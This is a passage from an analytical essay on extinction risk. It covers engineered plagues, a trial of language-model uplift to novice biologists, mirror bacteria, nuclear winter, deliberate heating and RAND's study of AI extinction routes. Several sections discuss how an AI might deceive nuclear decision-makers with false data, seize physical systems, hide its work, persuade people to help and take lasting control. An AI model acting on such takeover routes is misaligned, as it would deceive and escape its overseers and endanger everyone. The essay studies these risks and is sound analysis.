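If *R* is 3, *s* is about 6%. In a world of 8.2 billion people, nearly 500 million would escape infection, even if nobody took any precautions and the disease killed everyone it infected. However, the model assumes that people meet less often as the population thins. If survivors kept gathering in the same numbers, the disease could keep spreading.

An engineered plague that killed most of its victims would frighten people far more than Covid-19 did, so they would probably avoid one another. Communities can also shut themselves off. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed its ports against influenza, and nobody there died of it. In nearby Western Samoa, where a ship landed infected passengers, the disease killed about a fifth of the population.

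A disease can spread faster than medicine can respond. In 2020 companies developed Covid-19 vaccines in under a year, but the disease had already spread around the world. A much deadlier disease might kill or scare away the people who run the laboratories and factories. RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Defense* therefore examines protection that works before anyone has identified the germ, such as respirators, air cleaning and sealed safe zones. It tests these against a disease that spreads fast, one that spreads silently before anyone has symptoms, and one that multiplies in the environment. People who keep essential services running would get protection first.

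An engineered disease might weaken some of these checks. Its maker could not test in advance whether it weakened them enough, because no laboratory can reproduce how billions of frightened people would behave. A maker who wanted to harm only one country would have as little control over the result as Herbert's biologist.

The record of natural plagues is somewhat reassuring. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, and European societies recovered. But disease has probably driven other species extinct. In 2019 the ecologist Ben Scheele and his colleagues estimated that a fungal disease had contributed to the decline of about 500 amphibian species, 90 of which were presumed extinct, though other researchers have questioned the figures. The fungus can survive when its victims become scarce because it also lives on amphibians that tolerate it, whereas a disease that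 depends on people alone would run out of hosts as they died or isolated themselves.

### The people a plague would miss

In RAND's 2025 study of extinction risk, Vermeer and the team he led judged pathogens a plausible threat to the whole species, partly because an AI could help them spread worldwide quickly. Vermeer sees the communities that would isolate themselves as the main obstacle to killing everyone. He writes in Scientific American that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, and that each would be immensely difficult to carry out. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) says the study found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

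Some communities are already isolated. About a thousand people spend the winter at research stations in Antarctica, and more than a hundred groups in the Amazon and elsewhere avoid all contact with outsiders. Others could close their harbours or roads, though a disease that spreads without symptoms might arrive before they knew they had to. They would then need to feed themselves for as long as the danger lasted.

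A contagious disease travels with people, and flights and shipping would stop if most people were dead or in hiding. A plague deadly enough to threaten the species would therefore tend to end the travel that could spread it to the most remote survivors. It would then reach them only if somebody carried it there after society had collapsed.

A lone terrorist could not do that. For a disease that spreads only between people, the evidence for a risk of enormous loss of life, and perhaps of civilisational collapse, is much stronger than the evidence for a risk of extinction. An AI that could operate without people might overcome the obstacle, but it would first have to gain the lasting control described in takeover scenarios.

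### Whether AI makes an attack easier

Joy's small-group argument depends on how many people could start a plague. AI could increase that number by giving *uplift*, which means helping people do more than they could with the other help available. Language models do very well on written biology tests, but sceptics reply that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from instructions.

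*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment on this question, conducted in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned each to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that stood in for parts of the work of making a virus. The main measure was how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks.

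| Completed the core sequence | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| What happened | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The gap between 5.2% and 6.6% could easily be chance. Still, the group with language models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together. It estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, more than a doubling. The estimate for the core sequence as a whole was 1.32, so there is no sign that a small advantage on each task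 multiplied into a large one.

Participants' opinions fit the sceptics' view of practical skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the weeks, people who had language models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them increasingly believed they were missing something.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence. The task was easier than a real attempt in that participants had an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, but harder in that they had limited time and could not study at home. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

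The trial cannot show how much the models of 2026 would help. The models available at the start were released in the first half of 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. Newer models can do much longer tasks on their own, and users may also have become better at getting help from them. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, which creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to make a bomb. His success shows that a determined amateur can sometimes learn a difficult practical skill. But one success is little evidence of how often others fail, and making a bomb doesn't involve keeping a pathogen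 alive.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI had begun treating some of its models as highly capable in biology in 2025 as a precaution, while saying that it had no definitive evidence they could help a novice cause severe harm.

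These findings are compatible with the trial, because a novice who cannot handle basic equipment may gain little from advice that would save an expert months. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore least informative about experts like Herbert's biologist, the person Joy feared most. Anthropic's statement is more relevant, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust because the company tests its own models and cannot safely publish everything it finds.

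Even large uplift would mainly make an outbreak more likely. Making a disease that killed everyone would be far harder than anything in the trial.

### Mirror-image life

A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would be the nearest real counterpart to grey goo. It would be a living cell, so its makers would not need to build it atom by atom or invent a machine that feeds itself.

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, a property called *chirality*. Living things use one form almost exclusively, building proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and DNA from "right-handed" units. Molecules in the body fit together largely by shape, so a mirror-image molecule often fits as badly as a left glove on a right hand. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026) gives the example of mirror-image glucose, which tastes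 sweet but provides no energy. An inventor patented it as a sweetener decades ago, but it cost too much to make.

Single mirror molecules are useful because the body breaks them down slowly and they provoke little immune response. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. Single mirror molecules cannot reproduce. *Mirror Life* (2026), from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rates their risks as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high".

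The warning came from 38 scientists in the journal *Science* in December 2024. They included J. Craig Venter, whose institute made the bacterium with 473 genes. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote that most of them had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk, and some had hoped to create such cells. A warning from people with a professional interest in continuing the work deserves more weight than one from people who already opposed it.

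They argue that nutrients with no handedness are common enough in nature and in animals' bodies for mirror bacteria to grow outside a laboratory. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microscopic predators that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Most antibiotics that other microbes produce might not work on mirror bacteria either.

The immune system might do little to stop mirror bacteria inside a body. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and the lining of the gut, and the immune system normally clears them, partly by recognising the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror-image proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells inspect, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. If the immune system failed to respond, even a bacterium with no special adaptations for causing disease might multiply until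 it killed its host. Babies born without a working immune system usually die of infections in infancy if they are not treated.

Many kinds of animals and plants might have the same weakness. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections across "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans".

| | Grey goo | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Closest thing in existence | Small patterns of carbon atoms on silicon | Ordinary bacteria, and single mirror-image molecules |
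| Food | Almost any living matter | Mainly nutrients with no handedness |
| How people would die | Machines consume them or their food | Infection, and perhaps the loss of crops and livestock |
| Main limit on speed | Waste heat | Scarce nutrients |
| Natural enemies | Probably none | Probably few |

The fact that ordinary bacteria have not overrun the planet is little reassurance about mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues point out that evolution cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so the absence of mirror life over billions of years does not show that it would fail.

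Mirror bacteria would also threaten isolated populations, whose survival is the main obstacle to extinction by plague. People on a remote island can refuse to let ships land, but they cannot keep out bacteria that live in soil and water and travel with birds. The bacteria would remain in the environment after infected people died. Mirror antibiotics might save some patients, but drugs work less well without help from the immune system, and nobody could treat every field and forest.

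Extinction would still require more than the scientists' worst case, because infections in a substantial fraction of species would leave many others alive. Some people might resist infection or live on surviving crops. Mirror bacteria would probably spread more slowly than grey goo, leaving time to build shelters with filtered air and sterile greenhouses. But keeping a self-sustaining population alive in them for generations would be extremely hard.

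### How much of this is guesswork

Experiments so far have involved only mirror molecules, so every claim about mirror cells is an extrapolation. Mirror cells would be unable to use many of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria eat. No one knows whether freedom from predators would make up for this disadvantage, and the answer could differ between a pond and a human lung.

The immune system may also offer more protection than the warning suggests. Antibodies are extremely varied, and material from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cites at least one study in which some antibodies preferred right-handed amino acids. The body might therefore make antibodies against a mirror cell's surface, but nobody has tested this experimentally. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026), a Russian-language news report, British government advisers have also said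 that the reversed shapes that hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system might make it less able to infect cells in some of the ways that bacteria do.

Researchers can safely study some questions about mirror bacteria using molecules that cannot reproduce. They could settle the largest questions only by making the organism, and the first test might itself cause a disaster. "Confronting risks of mirror life", published in *Science*, concludes that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. This is a sensible rule under so much uncertainty, especially since the paper found few benefits that scientists could not obtain in other ways. The rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to make the bacteria, but it does not show that the worst case is probable.

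### How far off mirror life is

In December 2024, Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away. The UN board repeated that estimate in 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that substantial technical barriers remain and that overcoming them would take large investments of time and money. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), cites expert estimates that mirror life could be created within the next few decades.

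In 2026, researchers in a related field at the University of Minnesota reported assembling a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, from non-living chemicals. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times stresses that it is neither mirror life nor really alive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2026 that an AI more capable than any that existed then could considerably reduce the time needed to create a mirror bacterium.

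In 2010 *Wired*, the magazine that had published Joy's essay, reported that a mirror microbe might wipe out life as we know it. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026) reports that synthetic biologists did not take the threat seriously at the time. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist and one of the *Science* authors, says the argument was almost wholly theoretical 20 years ago.

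### What governments and scientists have decided

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million for work towards mirror cells. Kate Adamala, the warning's lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a major grant of this kind, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* (2026). Mint reported in May that the researchers' voluntary halt had held so far.

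The US government reversed its position on 20 July 2026 with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous. A footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue detailed guidance. Institutions that receive federal money must also report any such research that others fund.

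The policy has large gaps. It does not prohibit privately funded work, and it states that stopping all such research would require further legislation. It only strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to set up equivalent checks, and warns that failing to do so could affect their chances of receiving federal money later. Purely computational research remains legal unless it involves a country, institution or person that the US government has listed as a concern.

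International bodies have issued advice on mirror organisms but no binding ban. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium, and the UN board wants a global forum to develop rules. Scientists and policymakers met in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026 to work on recommendations. They have not agreed how early in the work toward a mirror cell a ban should begin, because the techniques that would bring one closer also produce useful medicines. Kalra and colleagues argue that governments must settle such questions before anyone creates a working mirror organism, since the first one might be impossible to contain.

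## Nuclear war, deliberate heating and the RAND study

The RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines three ways to kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet. Michael Vermeer wrote it with Lathrop, an engineer, and Moon, a mathematician, to test the popular claim that AI could wipe out humanity.

By then, hundreds of prominent people had signed a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* recounts. (Vermeer's article misdates the statement to 2024.) Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally worry that people will turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it, but neither scenario includes an account of how the last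 survivors would die.

### Could it succeed?

Vermeer's team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". People, they reasoned, are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They left aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed. A collapse with survivors did not count. (An earlier assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security, RAND (2024), had covered catastrophes more broadly, including asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.)

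This approach replaces arguments about machines' future goals, which nobody can settle yet, with questions about soot, farmland and chemical output. Although one convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, finding none of the three convincing would not confirm it, because an AI might use some other method. The Existential Risk Observatory complains that RAND gave no reason why a future AI should limit itself to these three.

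### Twelve thousand warheads

Vermeer supposes that an AI could somehow launch every nuclear warhead in the world, and concludes that some people would most likely survive. The supposition is generous to the AI. The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime* reports estimates for January 2026 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI):

| Warheads | Number |
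|---|---|
| All warheads | 12,187 |
| In military stockpiles | about 9,745 |
| Deployed with missiles and aircraft | about 4,012 |
| Deployed and at the highest readiness | 2,100 to 2,200 |

An AI that seized the launch systems could fire at most the third of nuclear warheads that are deployed. People would have to take the rest out of storage and load them, and about 2,400 of those are not in military stockpiles.

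If all 12,187 nuclear warheads exploded and each flattened 100 square kilometres, which is more than most of them would, they would flatten less than 1% of the Earth's land. They could kill billions if they fell on cities, but about 3.5 billion people live in the countryside.

Fallout would reach much further than the blast, but Vermeer says there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. The world has about 1,300 square kilometres of cropland per warhead, nearly the area of Greater London, and roughly twice that in pasture. Radiation from fresh fallout also drops quickly, to about a tenth after seven hours and a hundredth after two days, so people who stay under cover at first avoid much of the dose. Some land would remain contaminated for years.

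### Nuclear winter

The greatest danger to people far from the fighting would be smoke. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. But if burning cities sent soot into the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, it could stay there for years. The soot would absorb sunlight, which would warm it and lift it higher. The ground below would become darker, colder and drier, and crops would fail.

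Scientists first described this "nuclear winter" in the early 1980s. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) traces the dispute that followed between the astrophysicist Carl Sagan, who helped introduce the idea, and the weapons physicist Edward Teller, who thought the climate effects too uncertain to predict. Research revived in 2007. The new models suggested that, even though arsenals had become much smaller, a war between the United States and Russia could cool the planet at least as much as the coldest part of the last Ice Age.

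In 2022 Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated what this would do to the food supply. In their worst case, 150 million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere, and after two years more than 5 billion people have died, mostly of hunger, and more than a billion are still alive. In their simulations Australia could still feed its people, mainly on wheat, though refugees might overwhelm it. The toll could keep rising as poor harvests continued, but even this very pessimistic estimate is a long way from extinction.

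Critics doubt that so much soot would rise so high. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, simulated a regional war and found that too little reached the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, explains why this is hard to predict. Modern cities may burn differently from cities that burned in the past, and nobody knows how well rubble burns. A blast can put out fires as well as start them. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than now exist, and some assumed that countries would use their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. The largest war the reviewers proposed for future modelling involves 2,000 warheads. They did no modelling, did not say how cold the planet would become, and excluded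 fallout from their review.

Ross suspects that institutional interests influence the sceptics. If even a successful first strike would starve the country that launched it, threatening one makes less sense, and the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps the threat credible. That is a good reason to check the laboratories' work, but it isn't evidence about how high soot rises. Ross's article appeared in the journal of the Arms Control Association, which is itself an advocacy group. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

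Which side is right matters greatly for the death toll, but less for whether anyone would survive. The winter would be mild if the laboratories are right, but even if their opponents are right and billions starve, some farmland would still produce food.

Vermeer's comparison with the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs is less convincing evidence for his conclusion than the crop models are. He says that even bombs aimed at the most fuel-rich places on Earth would produce less ash than the impact did. A 2017 simulation of the impact by Charles Bardeen and colleagues used 15 billion tonnes of soot, a hundred times as much as Xia's worst case. But darkness does not increase in proportion to soot. If one layer of smoke lets through half the sunlight, two let through a quarter and three an eighth, so each layer blocks less light than the one before. The National Academies note that the effect may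 level off like this. A hundredth of the asteroid's soot could therefore cause far more than a hundredth of its darkness. A disaster could be milder than the asteroid impact and still be too severe for people to survive.

That conclusion also depends on the size of today's arsenals. In the comments on the online essay *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, its author accepted that the argument covers only present risks, since the world had over 70,000 warheads during the Cold War and might build that many again. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) warns that states are relying more on these weapons, reversing decades of efforts to reduce them.

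### AI in nuclear command

AI could make a nuclear war more likely, but it would not make warheads any deadlier. In the equation for the probability of extinction, it would raise P(*C*), the chance of the catastrophe, and leave *Q*, the chance of surviving it, about the same.

Computers have already come close to starting a war by mistake. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was monitoring computers that searched satellite data for American missiles when his screen flashed the word "Launch" (World Economic Forum, 2018). He reported a false alarm because the system showed only five missiles and he thought a real attack would involve many more. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

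The Sociable lists three ways in which RAND's researchers thought AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons:

- a government deliberately gives AI a part in nuclear decisions;
- AI deceives the people who make those decisions, either with propaganda that makes a strike seem necessary or with false technical data;
- AI takes control of nuclear systems without authorisation.

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This addresses only the first route, because a president who orders a strike on the basis of forged radar data is still a human making the decision. But to fool someone as careful as Petrov, an AI would have to tamper with several independent warning systems so that they all gave matching false data.

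AI could also raise the risk without being connected to the weapons. Government Executive (2018) describes workshops at which experts told RAND that AI could help one country find and target another's nuclear forces. A country that feared losing its missiles might keep more of them ready to fire, or fire them sooner in a crisis. Commanders might also act on advice from an AI that had received wrong information. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas and colleagues outline six ways AI used in, around or against nuclear command systems could make escalation more likely.

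### Heating the planet on purpose

RAND's researchers worried more about heat. Vermeer thinks people could survive ordinary global warming, even if AI accelerated it, by moving as far as the poles if necessary. Sweating stops cooling the body when the air is too hot and humid. In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that about 7°C of global warming would sometimes push a few places past that limit, and that 11°C to 12°C would extend the danger to the regions where most people now live, though cooler places would remain.

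Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would make all of Earth uninhabitable for people. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of its starting hypothesis. The estimate has received far less scrutiny than nuclear winter, and Vermeer's article does not show how it was calculated.

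The attempt would be very hard to hide. Making 300 million tonnes over ten years would require producing about 82,000 tonnes a day, more than a typical large chemical tanker carries. The factories would need raw materials, electricity and transport on a matching scale, which suppliers, customs officers and people studying satellite images could notice.

Measurements of the air would also provide evidence. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned gas that damages the ozone layer had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there took action. If the heating gases escaped as factories made them, the ten-year programme would release over 2,000 times that increase each year. An AI could store the gases and release them all at once, but it would need about three times the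 capacity of the United States' emergency oil reserve. If 1% of a full stockpile leaked in a year, that would still be more than 200 times the increase reported in 2018.

Detection would help only if someone could act on it. A government that wanted the gases made could refuse inspections, and an AI that already controlled governments could stop them from responding. The air and sea would take time to heat up after a release, and people might use that time to start reflecting sunlight away from the planet, but they would have to keep doing so for as long as the gases lasted.

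RAND's researchers admitted that it was unclear what AI would contribute to such a scheme. A determined state with a large chemical industry might attempt it without AI. They called heating only a potential refutation because they had found a physical process that might kill everyone, but had not shown that AI would make anyone more able to carry it out.

### Four capabilities

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

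1. the objective of causing it;
2. control of the necessary physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep going without people.

Vermeer says an AI would need all four to succeed, but thinks somebody could plausibly build one that has them, perhaps unintentionally. The table applies his list to routes that RAND did not examine.

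| | Robot uprising | Grey goo | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective of extinction | Needed in the film version, but not in a drone war that nobody can stop | Not needed if the release is an accident | Not needed |
| Control of physical systems | Needed | Not needed after release | Needed, but people hand it over |
| Human help and concealment | Help needed, but no secrecy if governments build the army themselves | Needed only to prepare a deliberate attack | People help openly |
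| Survival without people | Needed to finish the killing | Needed by the replicators, not by an AI | Needed |

The intent to cause extinction is the least secure item on the list. An economy that takes over the farmland, or a machine that consumes it, can kill people without anyone intending it. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, thought an AI in control was more likely to kill everyone through industrial expansion than because it wanted them dead. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, likewise says that extinction could come quickly through a rogue AI or more gradually. RAND's finding that extinction requires intent holds only for the three methods its researchers studied.

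The requirement that an AI be able to survive without people has better support because of the closure problem, since robots that killed the people who maintain them would soon stop working. Deliberate heating may be an exception, even among RAND's own scenarios. The Sociable lists only large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective of extinction as minimum requirements for it. The gases would keep trapping heat after the AI that released them had lost its electricity. Most goals give an AI a reason to keep itself running, but an AI whose only goal was extinction would not need to outlast people.

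RAND's researchers also considered combined attacks, in which a pathogen would kill most people and nuclear weapons could then strike the surviving population centres. The pathogen would not have to be more than 99% lethal. This undermines the argument that people are too dispersed for bombs to reach. If 820,000 people survived in groups of 1,000, there would be 820 groups, far fewer than the number of warheads now at the highest readiness. The attacker would still have to find every group, and the missiles would have to work after the society that maintained them had collapsed. Even without a second attack, a small population would be less able to withstand the next natural disaster.

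### An AI that need not hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory argues that RAND used the wrong threshold, because those who seize power rarely do it by killing everybody. The German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI might likewise only need to show overwhelming strength. It could also spread persuasive falsehoods, or steal money and hire people to do its work. Once in control, it would not need to hurry, and could make some people kill others or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext.

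An AI in control could more easily acquire two of RAND's four capabilities. It would no longer have to hide, and it could keep people working until machines could replace them. Being widely dispersed would also protect people less against an attacker with centuries to search.

One reader objected that the reply changed the question, since losing control would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. That is true of a single exchange of missiles, but RAND also claimed to have identified what any successful attempt would require, and time changes those requirements. The reader also asked for a concrete strategy, which is a stronger complaint because the Observatory had not supplied one.

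Rotterdam is also a doubtful precedent. Germany already had an army in the Netherlands and threatened to bomb other cities, and the Dutch were much weaker than the Germans. The Dutch were free again within five years because other countries fought on. If an AI had beaten every country, nobody would be left to come to the rescue, but the example does not show how an AI could do that.

Unlimited time does not give an AI a motive either. The Observatory says that an AI in control could bring about extinction "if desired", which still requires a motive, the first item on RAND's list. An AI with nothing to fear from people would have lost one of its main reasons for killing them. It might still destroy them as a side effect of its industry, and then its lack of hurry would matter very little.

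## Giving up dangerous technologies, and the alternatives

A plague, a swarm of replicators or an AI that had taken control would be much easier to prevent than to stop. Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that people would stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. Governments and scientists have tried this several times on a smaller scale, with mixed results.

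### How Joy rules out everything else

Joy arrives at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. One is to leave Earth, which he thinks humanity might need to do by the middle of this century if Kurzweil's and Moravec's timetable is right. Some people had already proposed colonising the galaxy with self-replicating probes. But most people would stay behind, and Joy asks who would take responsibility for them. He also suspects that the colonists' problems would follow them. Because of the closure problem, a young colony would also depend on parts from Earth, so it might not survive long after a catastrophe here.

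Joy then considers defensive shields, using the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. He quotes the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that a very expensive local defence might let through only a few per cent of the missiles, but that the idea of a shield over the whole country was nonsense. Clarke added that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but that the same technology would produce weapons far worse than missiles. Joy similarly expects that shields against genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the threats.

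Joy cites a paper in which David Forrest points out that no company could pay for the destruction of the biosphere. The threat of being sued for damages therefore cannot make developers careful enough either, which leaves only limits on research.

Joy does not hold all these options to the same standard. He rejects shields partly because some threats would get through, but some people would also evade a ban. If a machine can copy itself, a single breach of either might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He also treats the options as alternatives, although a partial ban could give people time to build defences.

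### Policing a ban

Joy thought verifying relinquishment would be difficult but possible. Inspectors would need access to laboratories and computer networks. Companies would have to reveal much more about their work, in return for new intellectual property protections. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and would report violations even at great personal sacrifice.

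Joy wrote that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it is to verify that the forbidden work has stopped. Nuclear weapons were a fairly easy case in 1945, partly because inspectors could detect tests and measure radioactivity. Joy admitted that the newer technologies were harder to police because they had commercial developers and mixed uses. He therefore wanted a system like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", and expected strong resistance from people who valued their privacy and trade secrets.

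Joy was right that inspections would meet resistance, but the biological weapons checks he wanted to use as a model barely existed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections, arguing that they would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which Joy also mentions, is a better model. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, and in 2023 they confirmed the destruction of the last stockpile declared by any member. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, but the treaty shows that a profitable industry can operate under inspection, at least when the forbidden products are a tiny part of its business.

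### Biological weapons, the bomb and Asilomar

Joy's "shining example of relinquishment" is the American decision to give up biological weapons. President Richard Nixon ended the programme in November 1969 without waiting for any other country to do the same. Joy explains that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy to copy, so the United States would be safer if it didn't develop them. The United States also thought it could do without them, since Nixon's advisers doubted they would be of much use in battle and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

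The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which the authorities blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Joy discusses none of this, although Russia had admitted to the programme in 1992. It fits his rule about verification well, since a weapons laboratory can look just like a vaccine laboratory from outside.

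The Baruch Plan was an attempt to control nuclear weapons before an arms race began. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, helped write a proposal for countries to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international agency. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a version to the United Nations, with punishments that no country could veto. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought that the punishments doomed the plan, but that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. Under the plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union had no bombs at the time and first tested one in 1949.

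Joy leaves out a more encouraging case. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as evidence accumulated that the early fears had been exaggerated.

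| | Military value | How easily outsiders could see a breach | Who had to agree | Profit at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons, 1969 | Low, in American eyes | Not easily | One government | None | The United States stopped |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | High, in Soviet eyes | Not easily | Every government | Little | The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale |
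| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Enormous | Fairly easily | Two rival powers above all | Distant | The rivals never agreed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Uncertain | Partly, through publications and grants | A few hundred laboratories | Very little yet | Scientists paused, then resumed under rules |

These four cases suggest, but do not prove, that military value matters most in whether a technology is given up. Nuclear weapons were the easiest to detect, yet efforts to control them failed. The pause on recombinant DNA held even though an experiment would have been easy to hide. Ease of detection becomes important when a government has signed a treaty it would like to break. Having few parties helps only if they trust one another, as Berg's colleagues did and Truman and Stalin did not.

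Profit is the least tested of the four conditions. Genentech, the first big company to use recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, so nobody had a business to lose by pausing in 1974. Joy's proposal looks weakest on this condition, because he calls the new technologies the most lucrative ever seen.

Joy hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons would help create a habit of giving up dangerous technologies. He thought that even cutting the world's total to 100 warheads would remove the threat of extinction, but more than 12,000 remain.

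### Drexler's active shield

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had considered suppressing research but rejected the idea. He argued that if one country stopped alone, others would continue, and that a worldwide agreement would be very hard to verify. He instead proposed an *active shield*, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would find and destroy all dangerous replicators. Joy replied that nothing could prevent the shield from attacking the biosphere, just as an immune system can attack the body it protects.

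An obvious answer is to build defenders that cannot copy themselves. Freitas prefers such machines, and calculates how many would be enough. Suppose a defender takes a time *t* to find and disable one attacker, and an attacker takes a time *τ* to copy itself. Defenders can then hold the attackers' numbers steady if:

Mass of defenders ≥ (*t* ÷ *τ*) × mass of attackers

If *t* is 10 seconds and *τ* is 100 seconds, a tonne of defenders could hold back ten tonnes of attackers. While the attackers are multiplying, they have to stay hidden and feed themselves, which leaves them less capacity to fight. Freitas concedes that most of the defenders' advantage disappears once the attackers stop copying themselves and start destroying things. The outcome then depends on how many defenders are already in place.

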